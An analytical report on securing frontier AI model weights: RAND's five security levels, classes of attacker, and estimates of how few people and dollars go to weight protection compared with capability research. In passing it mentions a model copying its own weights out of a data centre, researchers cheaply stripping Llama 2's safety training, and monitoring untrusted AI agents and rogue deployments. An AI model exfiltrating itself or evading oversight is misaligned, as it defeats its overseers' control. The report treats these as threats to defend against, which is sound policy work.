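# Who works on securing AI model weights, how that effort compares with capability research, and why it is small

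## What is weight security, and how much of it would be enough?

Weight security is the work of keeping people from stealing, copying or tampering with an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model can do. During training, computers run huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. The finished weights are stored as a very large file. Anyone with a copy of that file, suitable chips and a description of how the numbers fit together (the model's architecture) can run the model.

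The most valuable weights belong to frontier AI companies, the few whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies work mostly on making models more capable, and a much smaller group of people works on protecting the weights. Anyone judging whether that group is too small has to decide which work counts as protection and which thieves the group needs to stop.

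### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND that gave the field its vocabulary, starts from this point. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that are now far behind today's. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

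The thief escapes the developer's safeguards as well. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they watch how customers use them. Neither protection works after a theft, because whoever holds the weights can run the model unwatched and train it further. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then ran the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave an example in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). His group took Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, and removed its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was a weak model even then, but the method needs only access to the weights. Ladish also expects thieves to be less careful than other possible owners, because a group under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it afterwards.

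By RAND's count, frontier weights had already leaked at least once, and arguably twice, when it wrote its report. It cited press accounts of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Companies also have a second kind of secret, the unpublished methods they use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares these methods with weights. Stolen weights are useful immediately, without further research. A stolen method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that thief can keep using it in later models. Methods are also much harder to guard, because a good training idea may be short enough to overhear in a phone call, while frontier weights run to terabytes and can stay on a few closely watched servers.

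### Thirty-eight ways in, five levels of defence

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. From the interviews and the published record, it compiled 38 ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely.

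Some of the 38 attack methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker control of the computer it plugs into. Others sound like fiction, such as software that uses the microphone of a phone on a desk to work out a password from the sound of typing, which the study's lead author describes in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. The list also includes bribery, blackmail, job candidates trained and sent by a foreign intelligence service, and, at the extreme, military takeover.

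RAND then defined five classes of attacker and had its experts judge how feasible each attack was for each class. According to RAND's press release for the study (2024), an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has a more than 80 percent chance. RAND based its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, on these judgements. Each level is a set of measures that should protect against one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures in the levels below it.

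| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice: multifactor login, software updates, a commercial cloud provider's protections |
| SL2 | Most professionals in search of an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and always under encryption; logs of sensitive access; outside security reviews |
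| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's access | Few people with access, and only through software that hinders copying; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; staff with experience of intelligence agencies; four layers |
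| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | Storage with no link to any outside network; supervised access for everyone; equipment only from extremely reliable sources; eight layers |

Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the study, count 167 individual measures in their talk *The AI Security Landscape*.

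To reach SL3, a company mostly has to do thoroughly what good corporate security teams already know how to do. At SL4, the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so it has to build the protection into specialised equipment, which makes researchers' work slower and less convenient. RAND's experts highly valued confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. They thought it would soon be feasible but was not ready for production in mid-2024. SL5 was not achievable at that time, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

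The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed on fundamentals at the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. A system at a high level is also only as secure as its weakest part, because excellent software defences don't protect against an engineer who takes a bribe.

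These levels are the only common scale in wide use, and most of the writing on them comes from a small group of people. The group includes Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security and contributed to much of the writing, and Dan Lahav, who co-founded Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says Nevo's work set a standard that many frontier companies now use, though this is RAND's own account of its influence.

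### Enough to stop whom?

RAND declined to say which security level a company should reach. Ladish argued for SL5, which is defined as the level for priority targets of the strongest states, because he expects those states to treat the leading AI companies that way. Nevo is more cautious in his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He wants the United States to develop the means of reaching SL5 and hold them ready, without necessarily using all of them at once, because nobody knows when a model will become important enough to justify the cost and delay.

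One objection is that theft matters less if competitors catch up anyway. RAND itself saw no point in guarding copies of a model that its developer has published, and a thief gains little from a closed model if an open one is nearly as good. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, answered this objection in a talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*. She argued that when two countries are closely matched, each has more reason to sabotage the other's models, and a developer sabotaged at the wrong moment might never recover its position. This is a good reason to protect weights against tampering, but it adds less to the case for preventing theft, which still depends on how far closed models are ahead of open ones.

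### How long it would take

Ladish, Thiergart and other outside observers all place the companies below SL5, so it matters how long reaching the higher levels would take. For the lower levels, the best guide is RAND's 2024 press release, which named seven measures for companies to take first. They included reducing the number of people with access, hardening the software used to access the weights, and bringing in outside testers. Few companies had adopted any of the seven, and RAND judged all of them feasible within a year. Most belong to SL3, so a year is a reasonable estimate of how long a company that already had the basics in place would need to implement the core of that level.

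The timing of the next level is harder to estimate. Thiergart's account implies that companies can reach SL4 alone but must work with government to reach SL5.

The usual figure for SL5 is five years, and it goes back to RAND. Ladish took from RAND's interim report of 2023 that some of the necessary research and development might last as long as that. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, drew a similar figure from the final study. Others have been more optimistic, or at least more ambitious:

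- Thiergart's task force, about 40 people from across the industry, said in May 2025 that it wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. (A standard for SL5, the subject of the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is part of that effort.)
- Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put the climb from SL3 to SL5 at about 12 months. The scenario has a government treating the job as a top priority after a rival state steals a model. Security professionals whom Dean polled at workshops leaned towards more than six months, also with top-priority government help.

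These figures conflict less than they seem to, because three years is a target and 12 months is what might be possible in a fictional emergency. Five years is the closest to an engineering estimate, but it is still an expert guess, since nobody had built such a facility. Nevo wrote that if national security came to depend on SL5 tomorrow, the country would still be "years away", and that full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a detailed design for one kind of SL5 building, which would run trained models. The design relies on strict partitions inside the system and on data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction.

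### What people mean by "AI security"

The people in this field are hard to count because the name "AI security" covers much more than weight security. Lahav and Nevo deliberately define it as a "broad tent" over everything where AI and security meet. That includes protecting models from attack, of which weight security is one part, and using AI to defend other computer systems, for example by writing safer code.

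Many people also use the term for misuse testing, which checks whether a model would help someone launch a cyberattack or make a pathogen. The RAND centre that Nevo now directs runs these tests as well as studying how to protect models, so its total staff would be a poor measure of how many people work on securing weights.

Lately people have also started using "security" for what they used to call AI safety. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change has some basis, because the two subjects overlap where a model might try to copy itself out of a data centre. Thiergart wants data centres to treat the AI models inside them as possible insider threats for this reason, and a defence against such copying would be both weight security and AI safety.

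The definition chosen can make a total several times larger or smaller. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere which areas of AI security mattered most. Two of the top ten areas mention weights: confidential computing, and a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold them. The rest include permission rules for AI agents and research on secure code. If a funder spread $10 million evenly over the ten, AI security in the broad sense would receive $10 million and weight security $2 million. A broader count of weight security might reach $3 million by including the first area on the list, a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

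### What to compare it with

Capability research, which this report compares with work on weight security, is research and engineering meant to make AI models able to do more, together with the computing power this work uses. It includes better model designs and training data, training runs, and the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. The definition excludes computing power used to answer customers' questions, although the same chips can do both jobs.

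Weight security is hard to separate cleanly from other work. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that good security rests on modern, well-run infrastructure, much of which an AI company needs for its research anyway. An engineer who keeps the servers up to date and correctly configured prevents both crashes and break-ins. Work on making models reliable can similarly be counted as either safety or capability research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They credit it with improving both how usable a model is and how well it follows its developers' intentions.

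A workable test for whether work counts as weight security is whether the company would stop doing it if nobody wanted to steal or tamper with its weights. Insider-threat programmes and tamper-resistant hardware for weights pass this test, but most software maintenance does not. Counts based on this test are low because they exclude the general engineers whose work the specialists depend on.

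## How many people work on it?

The most detailed published count comes from *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, posted in January 2026 by Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Chaver estimated that about 120 people had worked on five AI security problems, including 30 to 40 who had worked on protecting weights and algorithms from theft. Many of the 120 evidently had other work too, because Chaver put their combined effort at only 40 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTE).

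The count is so small that it depends heavily on whom Chaver left out. Including a few dozen more people at each of the big AI companies would multiply the total.

### How Chaver counted

Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem, estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects, and added up the results. The contributor figures are not adjusted for how much time each person gave. Chaver called the investigation "relatively shallow" and presented its conclusions as personal opinion rather than Coefficient Giving's position.

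The shortlist has five problems, but the first, protecting models, has two rows in Chaver's table, one for theft and one for tampering. The table also covers six other kinds of AI security work, several of which Chaver thought already had a reasonable supply of people and money.

| Problem | Examples of the work | Contributors | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 into practice; rules that demand high security from AI companies | 30–40 | Yes |
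| Tampering with models | Filtering training data; working out how someone could sabotage a model during development | 30–50 | Yes |
| Unauthorised use | Identity checks on users; ways to stop anyone running a stolen model at scale | 2–10 | Yes |
| Verifying the use of computing power | Checking what a data centre is training or running | 20–30 | Yes |
| Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts | Narrow permissions for AI agents; monitoring them inside the company | 5–15 | Yes |
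| Rogue deployments (models running without oversight) | Watching network boundaries and computing use; response plans | 1–5 | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 200 | No |
| Tests of models' hacking ability | Benchmarks; decoy systems that attract AI attackers | 70–80 | No |
| Recognising AI-driven attacks in the wild | Incident reporting | 5–10 | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Rewriting old code in Rust, a safer programming language | 150–200 | No |
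| AI-written code | Mathematical proofs that code is correct; automated testing | 120–150 | No |
| Epistemic security | Watermarks on AI output; proof of where digital evidence came from | 150–200 | No |

The six shortlist rows add up to between 88 and 150 people. The midpoint is 119, which is almost certainly where the headline figure of "about 120" comes from. So that figure includes the people working on tampering. Without them, the range would be 58 to 100, with a midpoint of 79.

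The match also suggests that Chaver added the rows without removing people who appear in more than one. Some people probably do, since the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *AI security*, describes the field as small and densely interconnected, with organisations that write papers together and share offices. The number of people could therefore be somewhat below 120, even if Chaver found every relevant project.

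### From contributors to full-time work

Chaver gave an FTE figure only for the whole shortlist. It was 40 to 60 FTE for 120 people, so the average contributor gave between a third and a half of a full-time job. If the people working on theft divided their time the same way, 30 to 40 contributors would amount to roughly 10 to 20 FTE.

That figure is an extrapolation that Chaver did not publish. It could easily be off, because the share of people working full-time may differ from row to row. A research organisation with a permanent team on weight security would raise it, and a task force whose members have other jobs would lower it. It can't go above 40 without adding people to Chaver's row.

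The row also doesn't quite match weight security, because it includes work on algorithmic secrets and leaves out tampering. Adding the whole tampering row gives 60 to 90 contributors, or 20 to 45 FTE at the same rate. This is somewhat high, because the tampering row includes filtering training data, which doesn't protect the finished file. For theft alone, 10 to 20 FTE is the better estimate.

### Compared with other AI security work

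Between 3 and 5 percent of the contributors in Chaver's table are listed under theft. Red-teaming has five to seven times as many people as theft, critical infrastructure four to seven times as many, and AI-written code three to five times as many.

These comparisons are rough, but they are more consistent than the comparisons with outside figures because the same person made all the estimates in the same way. Chaver must have counted narrowly in the large categories too. Far more than 200 people protect power grids and water systems from hackers, so the critical infrastructure row can only cover a particular set of AI-related projects.

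Chaver explains the difference by saying that defending against AI-assisted hacking already has mainstream attention. The organisations in those rows include the US Department of Homeland Security and DARPA (the US military's research agency), and Chaver expected more money from the US government and OpenAI. Protecting the models themselves has fewer such backers.

Even so, weight theft is one of the better-staffed problems on the shortlist, with a quarter to a third of the people working on those problems. Chaver found at most five people working on rogue deployments and at most ten on unauthorised use, so someone choosing a problem only because few people work on it would pick one of those first.

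### Compared with AI safety research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the newest broad headcount of AI safety, estimates the field at about 600 FTE in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Based on those totals, one FTE worked on weight theft for every 30 to 60 in technical safety research, or for every 55 to 110 in AI safety as a whole.

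The two groups barely overlap, so this is not weight security's share of AI safety. The analysis's AI security category contains five organisations with 21 FTE between them. One is Ladish's Palisade Research, but the analysis does not list RAND, Irregular or the SL5 Task Force anywhere. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also deliberately leaves out work like theirs, naming "SL4 datacentres" among the things it treats as closer to policy and products.

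Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people worked on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. About as many people seem to work on protecting weights from theft as on this one modest branch of technical AI safety.

The safety totals are also rough. Their author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what the author called an intuitive guess. A reader noted in the comments that the new edition had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count of technical researchers might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author's reply attributed the increase at least partly to a change in method. The old edition assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily, while the new one applied current staff numbers to every past year, which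 inflates the early figures.

If the reader was right anyway, technical safety had 900 to 1,200 FTE, which is 45 to 120 times as many as worked on weight theft. But Chaver's figures are probably undercounts of the same kind, and correcting only the technical safety count would exaggerate the gap.

### Compared with the staff of frontier AI companies

Capability research happens mostly inside companies that publish little about their staff. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked for personnel figures and didn't get them. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

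Glass.ai defined safety to include keeping AI tools secure, aligning them with human values and protecting users' mental health. The 373 may include some weight security staff, but nobody can tell how many. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

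Companies have an obvious reason to say this, but they have a point that the boundary is hard to draw. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, a third of what Glass.ai found the following March. Anthropic was growing fast, which explains some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from Glass.ai's much broader criteria, which included people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTE work "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour after their main training, which makes models both safer and more useful. Since careful counts of safety staff at a single company can differ threefold, a count of weight security staff could be just as far off.

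With 10 to 20 FTE and 11,000 employees, there is one FTE on weight theft for every 550 to 1,100 employees. This overstates the gap with capability research, because AI companies also employ salespeople, lawyers, support staff and engineers who keep the service running. If we assume that a quarter to a half of the 11,000 did capability research, there would have been 2,750 to 5,500 of them, or 140 to 550 for each FTE on weight theft. This range leaves out capability researchers at Meta, at Chinese companies and in universities, and including them would widen the gap.

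The companies have kept hiring since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) also reports that the figures come from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing, which makes them much more reliable than estimates based on LinkedIn. They cover the whole workforce, though, and do not show how many of the new employees are researchers.

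Chaver's count is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether weight security has kept up with capability research. The nearest evidence is from AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found technical safety staff growing by 21 percent a year, and a commenter thought capability research was growing by more like 30 to 40 percent. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Its weight security staff would have had to grow just as fast to keep their share of that workforce, in a field already short of skilled people.

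### Whom the count leaves out

The biggest uncertainty is whether Chaver counted the AI companies' security departments. Some of their employees are probably in the total. Chaver considered their work relevant, describing a security job at a frontier company as the most direct way to work on these problems, and Google and Anthropic appear in the row on recognising AI-driven attacks.

Chaver's theft row can't include most of the people who do this work. The 40 or so people in Thiergart's SL5 Task Force would alone account for the whole row, leaving out everyone at RAND and Irregular and everyone who guards weights at OpenAI. If 1 percent of Anthropic's present staff worked in security, that would be 53 people, more than Chaver found worldwide.

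The wording of the estimate also suggests that it leaves out routine security work. Chaver counted people who had "worked on significantly advancing these fields with regards to existential risk". A security engineer who reviews access to Anthropic's servers makes theft harder, but doesn't advance the field in this sense and may never think about existential risk. The examples in the theft row, SL5 and new rules for companies, also concern future protection more than guarding today's models day to day.

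This restriction suits Chaver's purpose, which was to find where additional people would do the most good. The post was partly a recruitment notice and invited readers to apply for Coefficient Giving's grants. A grantmaker can easily learn about a field's nonprofits and start-ups, since many of them ask for money, but it has much less insight into a company's security department. 80,000 Hours similarly excludes conventional cybersecurity jobs that merely involve AI tools, in order to concentrate on preventing catastrophes. It agrees that the field is small, but this is weak confirmation because it thanks Chaver for helping with its profile.

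The restriction makes less sense for measuring how well protected the weights are, because a thief has to get past the company's ordinary security engineers, whatever those engineers' motives. Some of their work, such as watching the servers that hold the weights, would pass the previous section's test for weight security, while other work, such as protecting payroll records, would not. Companies can also temporarily move engineers from other teams onto security, as Anthropic has done, and a search of job titles would miss them.

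Chaver acknowledged that the count probably misses independent and non-public research. That gap is likely to be larger for weight security than for most subjects, because a company that describes its defences in detail helps attackers. Intelligence agencies are even less likely to disclose how many staff study the theft of AI models. The count also leaves out Google's own security engineers, who protect the data centres that Google DeepMind uses, and their counterparts at the cloud providers that other AI companies rely on. The true number is therefore higher than Chaver's.

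The next table compares estimates under four definitions with the same 11,000 employees. Company security staff in the third row are assumed to make up 1 to 5 percent of the workforce. That range is based on Arb Research's figures for safety teams, which were under 5 percent of staff at one large AI company and under 1 percent at another. The last row converts Chaver's 783 to 990 contributors into FTE at the shortlist's rate, which may be too low for categories with more full-time staff.

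| Who counts | People | Employees of the four companies for each one | Capability researchers for each one, at a quarter to half of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | 10–20 FTE | 550–1,100 | 140–550 |
| Theft and tampering | 20–45 FTE | 240–550 | 60–275 |
| Theft and tampering, plus all company security staff | 130–595 | 18–85 | 5–42 |
| All twelve of Chaver's categories | 260–495 FTE | 22–42 | 6–21 |

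Capability researchers outnumber weight security workers under every definition, but the ratio falls from hundreds to one in the first row to between 5 and 42 to one in the third, which counts company security departments in full. The third row overcounts weight security workers, because those departments also protect customer data, office networks and much else, while the first leaves out most of the people who would notice a theft in progress. A fair ratio lies between the two, probably in the tens to one.

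Better information about the nonprofits would hardly narrow that range. If Chaver had missed half of the people outside the companies who work on theft, finding them would add 10 to 20 FTE, while raising the assumed share of company security staff who work on it from 1 to 5 percent adds 440 people.

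## How much money goes to it, beside spending on capabilities?

Headcounts miss part of the gap between weight security and capability research, because much of capability research is computing power that companies rent or build. For every dollar spent on weight security, between about $45 and $10,000 is spent on capabilities. The range is wide mainly because AI companies rarely publish their security budgets. Public grants can't replace those missing figures, because none of the sums listed below is identifiably for protecting weights.

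### Five public sums, none of them for weights alone

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety and security. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had allocated "more than $10 million" to AI security research and evaluations since its founding in 2023. The British government has announced much larger sums. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and an Eastern Eye report cover its October 2026 package. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* covers an earlier research fund. The dollar figures below assume $1.30 to the pound.

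| Sum | Date | Giver | What it pays for | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million | 2023 to June 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | AI security research and evaluations | Other AI security; any share for weights is unpublished |
| £27 million ($35 million) | February 2026 | The Alignment Project's backers, including British and Canadian public bodies, AI companies and foundations | About 60 research projects on making AI systems act as intended | Safety under a security name |
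| £120 million ($156 million) | October 2026 | British government | More testing and research at the AI Security Institute | Mostly safety under a security name |
| £60 million ($78 million) | October 2026 | British government | National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for cyber defence | Other AI security |
| £70 million ($91 million) | October 2026 | British government | A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | Other AI security |

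The five sums add up to about $370 million, and none of it is identifiably for securing weights. The Forum's money is the most likely to include some. If it were split evenly across Gekker and colleagues' ten priorities, weight security would again get $2 million to $3 million, or at most about $1 million a year. Even that may be too high, since Meserole's testimony has a section on distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, but none on the theft of weights.

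The AI Security Institute's £120 million is the largest sum in the table, but the institute tests powerful models before release, which doesn't make them harder to steal. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, whose £27 million pays for grants, computing and mentoring in alignment research. Some of the projects may make models less likely to copy their own weights out of a developer's systems, but they would not normally be budgeted as weight security.

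The October package also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the table omits because it has nothing to do with securing AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to support the biosecurity work. Pledges of this kind look bigger than they are. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so at its margins £200 million of credits would cost about £30 million to provide. (OpenAI's margins are thinner, so its share would cost it more.)

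The table leaves out philanthropic grants, venture capital and US federal programmes, so its total doesn't cover the whole field. Adding them would raise the broad figure but might not show much about spending on weight security. Chaver, whose employer Coefficient Giving is one of the field's main funders, directs people who want to work on AI security to two of its programmes, one that funds career changes and a general call for proposals on AI governance. A grant for a security engineer to work on SL5 could therefore be recorded as career development. Conversely, a grant to RAND's AI and security centre may pay for misuse testing.

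Venture capital is even harder to classify. Investors in a company like Irregular are paying for whatever it can sell, and Chaver warns of a large gap between what customers want now and the protections of SL5. Adding this investment to the AI companies' security budgets would also count some money twice, because those companies are among Irregular's customers.

A small total doesn't prove that funders have turned down good projects, either. Chaver found that outside the AI companies, groups able to turn policy researchers' proposals into working technology were "often missing", and Coefficient Giving was inviting people to start such groups.

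### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on capabilities

The best figures for spending on capabilities come from the documents that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in November 2026. These are more trustworthy than leaks or forecasts because a company can face legal liability for false statements in them.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It doesn't publish how it divides this between research and customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the split by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

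Internal use includes some work that isn't capability research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the number as typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If Claude found many of these issues, part of the $5.93 billion was security spending. But the figure leaves out researchers' pay, which is certainly large.

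Anthropic's computing costs rose steeply after June. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, so the third quarter cost about $9.9 billion. That is more than the $7.33 billion that Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports for all of 2025.

Not all of this increase bought more research. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computing came under short-term commitments, which cost much more than long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic buys capacity this way when customers want more than it has, so the research share may have fallen below two-thirds. The first-half figure is the safer basis for a ratio, and doubling it gives $11.9 billion a year.

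OpenAI's figures are less official. They come from financial documents that the independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained, which Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. According to the documents, OpenAI's research and development costs rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power. The revenue and operating loss in the documents imply total costs of $34 billion, which matches the figure that Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, takes from the Financial Times.

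The two companies also seem to divide their computing similarly. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI forecast of $665 billion for training and running models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that, again about two-thirds, was for training.

Anthropic's $11.9 billion and OpenAI's $19.2 billion add up to roughly $31 billion a year. This is a low estimate of capability spending because it excludes Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company, and because OpenAI's figure is from 2025 and its spending has accelerated since. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company will spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in, roughly 80 percent above its earlier forecast.

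Some larger published figures cannot be meaningfully compared with a year's security grants, because they cover many years and include the computing power that will answer customers' questions. Anthropic has signed computing and infrastructure contracts worth about $895 billion, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a similar total in a presentation OpenAI gave investors.

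### From sums to ratios

The narrow ratio needs an annual spending figure for work on weight theft. The public grants don't provide one, but Chaver's headcount allows an estimate because it includes people regardless of who pays them. Chaver's numbers imply 10 to 20 FTE on theft. If each costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total is between $3 million (10 people at $300,000) and $10 million (20 people at $500,000). Dividing $31 billion by these totals gives a ratio between 3,100 and 10,300 to one.

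The broad ratio includes all five public sums, regardless of how closely they relate to weights. The announcements of the British money don't make clear how many years it has to last. If all $370 million were spent in one year, the ratio would be 84 to one. If it were spread over three years, the ratio would be about 250 to one.

Neither calculation includes most of what AI companies pay their own security staff. Anthropic is the easiest to estimate, because it has published its headcount of about 5,300. If 1 to 5 percent of them work in security, as the earlier comparison of staff numbers assumed, Anthropic has 53 to 265 security employees. At $1 million each for pay, shares and tools, they would cost $53 million to $265 million a year. Anthropic spends 45 to 220 times as much on computing for capabilities.

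| What counts as security spending | Security, per year | Capabilities, per year | Capability dollars per security dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on theft that Chaver counted | $3–10 million | $31 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 3,100–10,300 |
| All five public sums, spent over three years | $123 million | $31 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 250 |
| All five public sums, spent in one year | $370 million | $31 billion (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 84 |
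| Anthropic's whole security staff (assumed size and cost) | $53–265 million | $11.9 billion (Anthropic) | 45–220 |

The last row is the most relevant to how well a real company's weights are protected, but it has the weakest evidence. It overstates spending on protecting weights in one way, because it again counts the whole security department. If half of the department's work protected weights, the ratio would double to between 90 and 450 to one. But the row also leaves out security costs that aren't attributed to a security department, and some of those are probably large.

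The gap between security and capabilities is probably widening faster in money than in staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 329 percent higher than a year earlier, while its headcount grew by about 170 percent over roughly the same period. If the security team grew as fast as the company and its cost per person stayed the same, computing spending per dollar of security spending would still have risen by about 60 percent.

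### Security costs that appear in no security budget

Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect it from theft, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the weights and to work on alignment. These may be the same delay.

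It's hard to say what such a delay costs. Anthropic runs all its computing as a single pool and has more demand from customers than it can meet, so it can use the chips to serve them instead. Postponing a training run could therefore bring in revenue in the short run, but Anthropic would lose money later if customers chose a competitor's newer model.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays", but he gave no figure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $7.7 billion per six weeks. If a six-week delay eventually cost the company 1 percent of six weeks' revenue, the loss would be $77 million, more than the low estimate for its entire security staff for a year. Only part of that loss would be attributable to weight security, because the time also went to alignment.

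More security spending may be counted as computing costs. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more research into similar environments. A restricted cluster presumably costs more than an ordinary one with the same chips, and the difference is security spending.

Anthropic's contracts commit it to spending $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. If security requirements added 1 percent to that, they would cost about $700 million, nearly twice the total of the five public sums. Nobody outside the company knows whether the real figure is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Finding out would improve the estimate more than a complete list of the world's grants would.

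### Is capability spending a sensible yardstick?

Security spending is worth comparing with capability spending mainly because capability spending roughly measures what there is to steal. A company that spends ten times as much on training as another is a more tempting target. The comparison also indicates priorities, because a lack of money can't explain a small security team at a company that can find another billion dollars for chips at short notice.

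The two budgets need not grow at the same rate, because many protections cost about the same whatever they protect. A company needs one system for checking who may open the weights, whether the model took 10,000 chips to train or 100,000. If its training costs quadruple and its security budget stays the same, the ratio of security to training spending falls by three quarters, even though the defences are no weaker. The defences may still have become inadequate, because a more valuable model attracts more capable thieves, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

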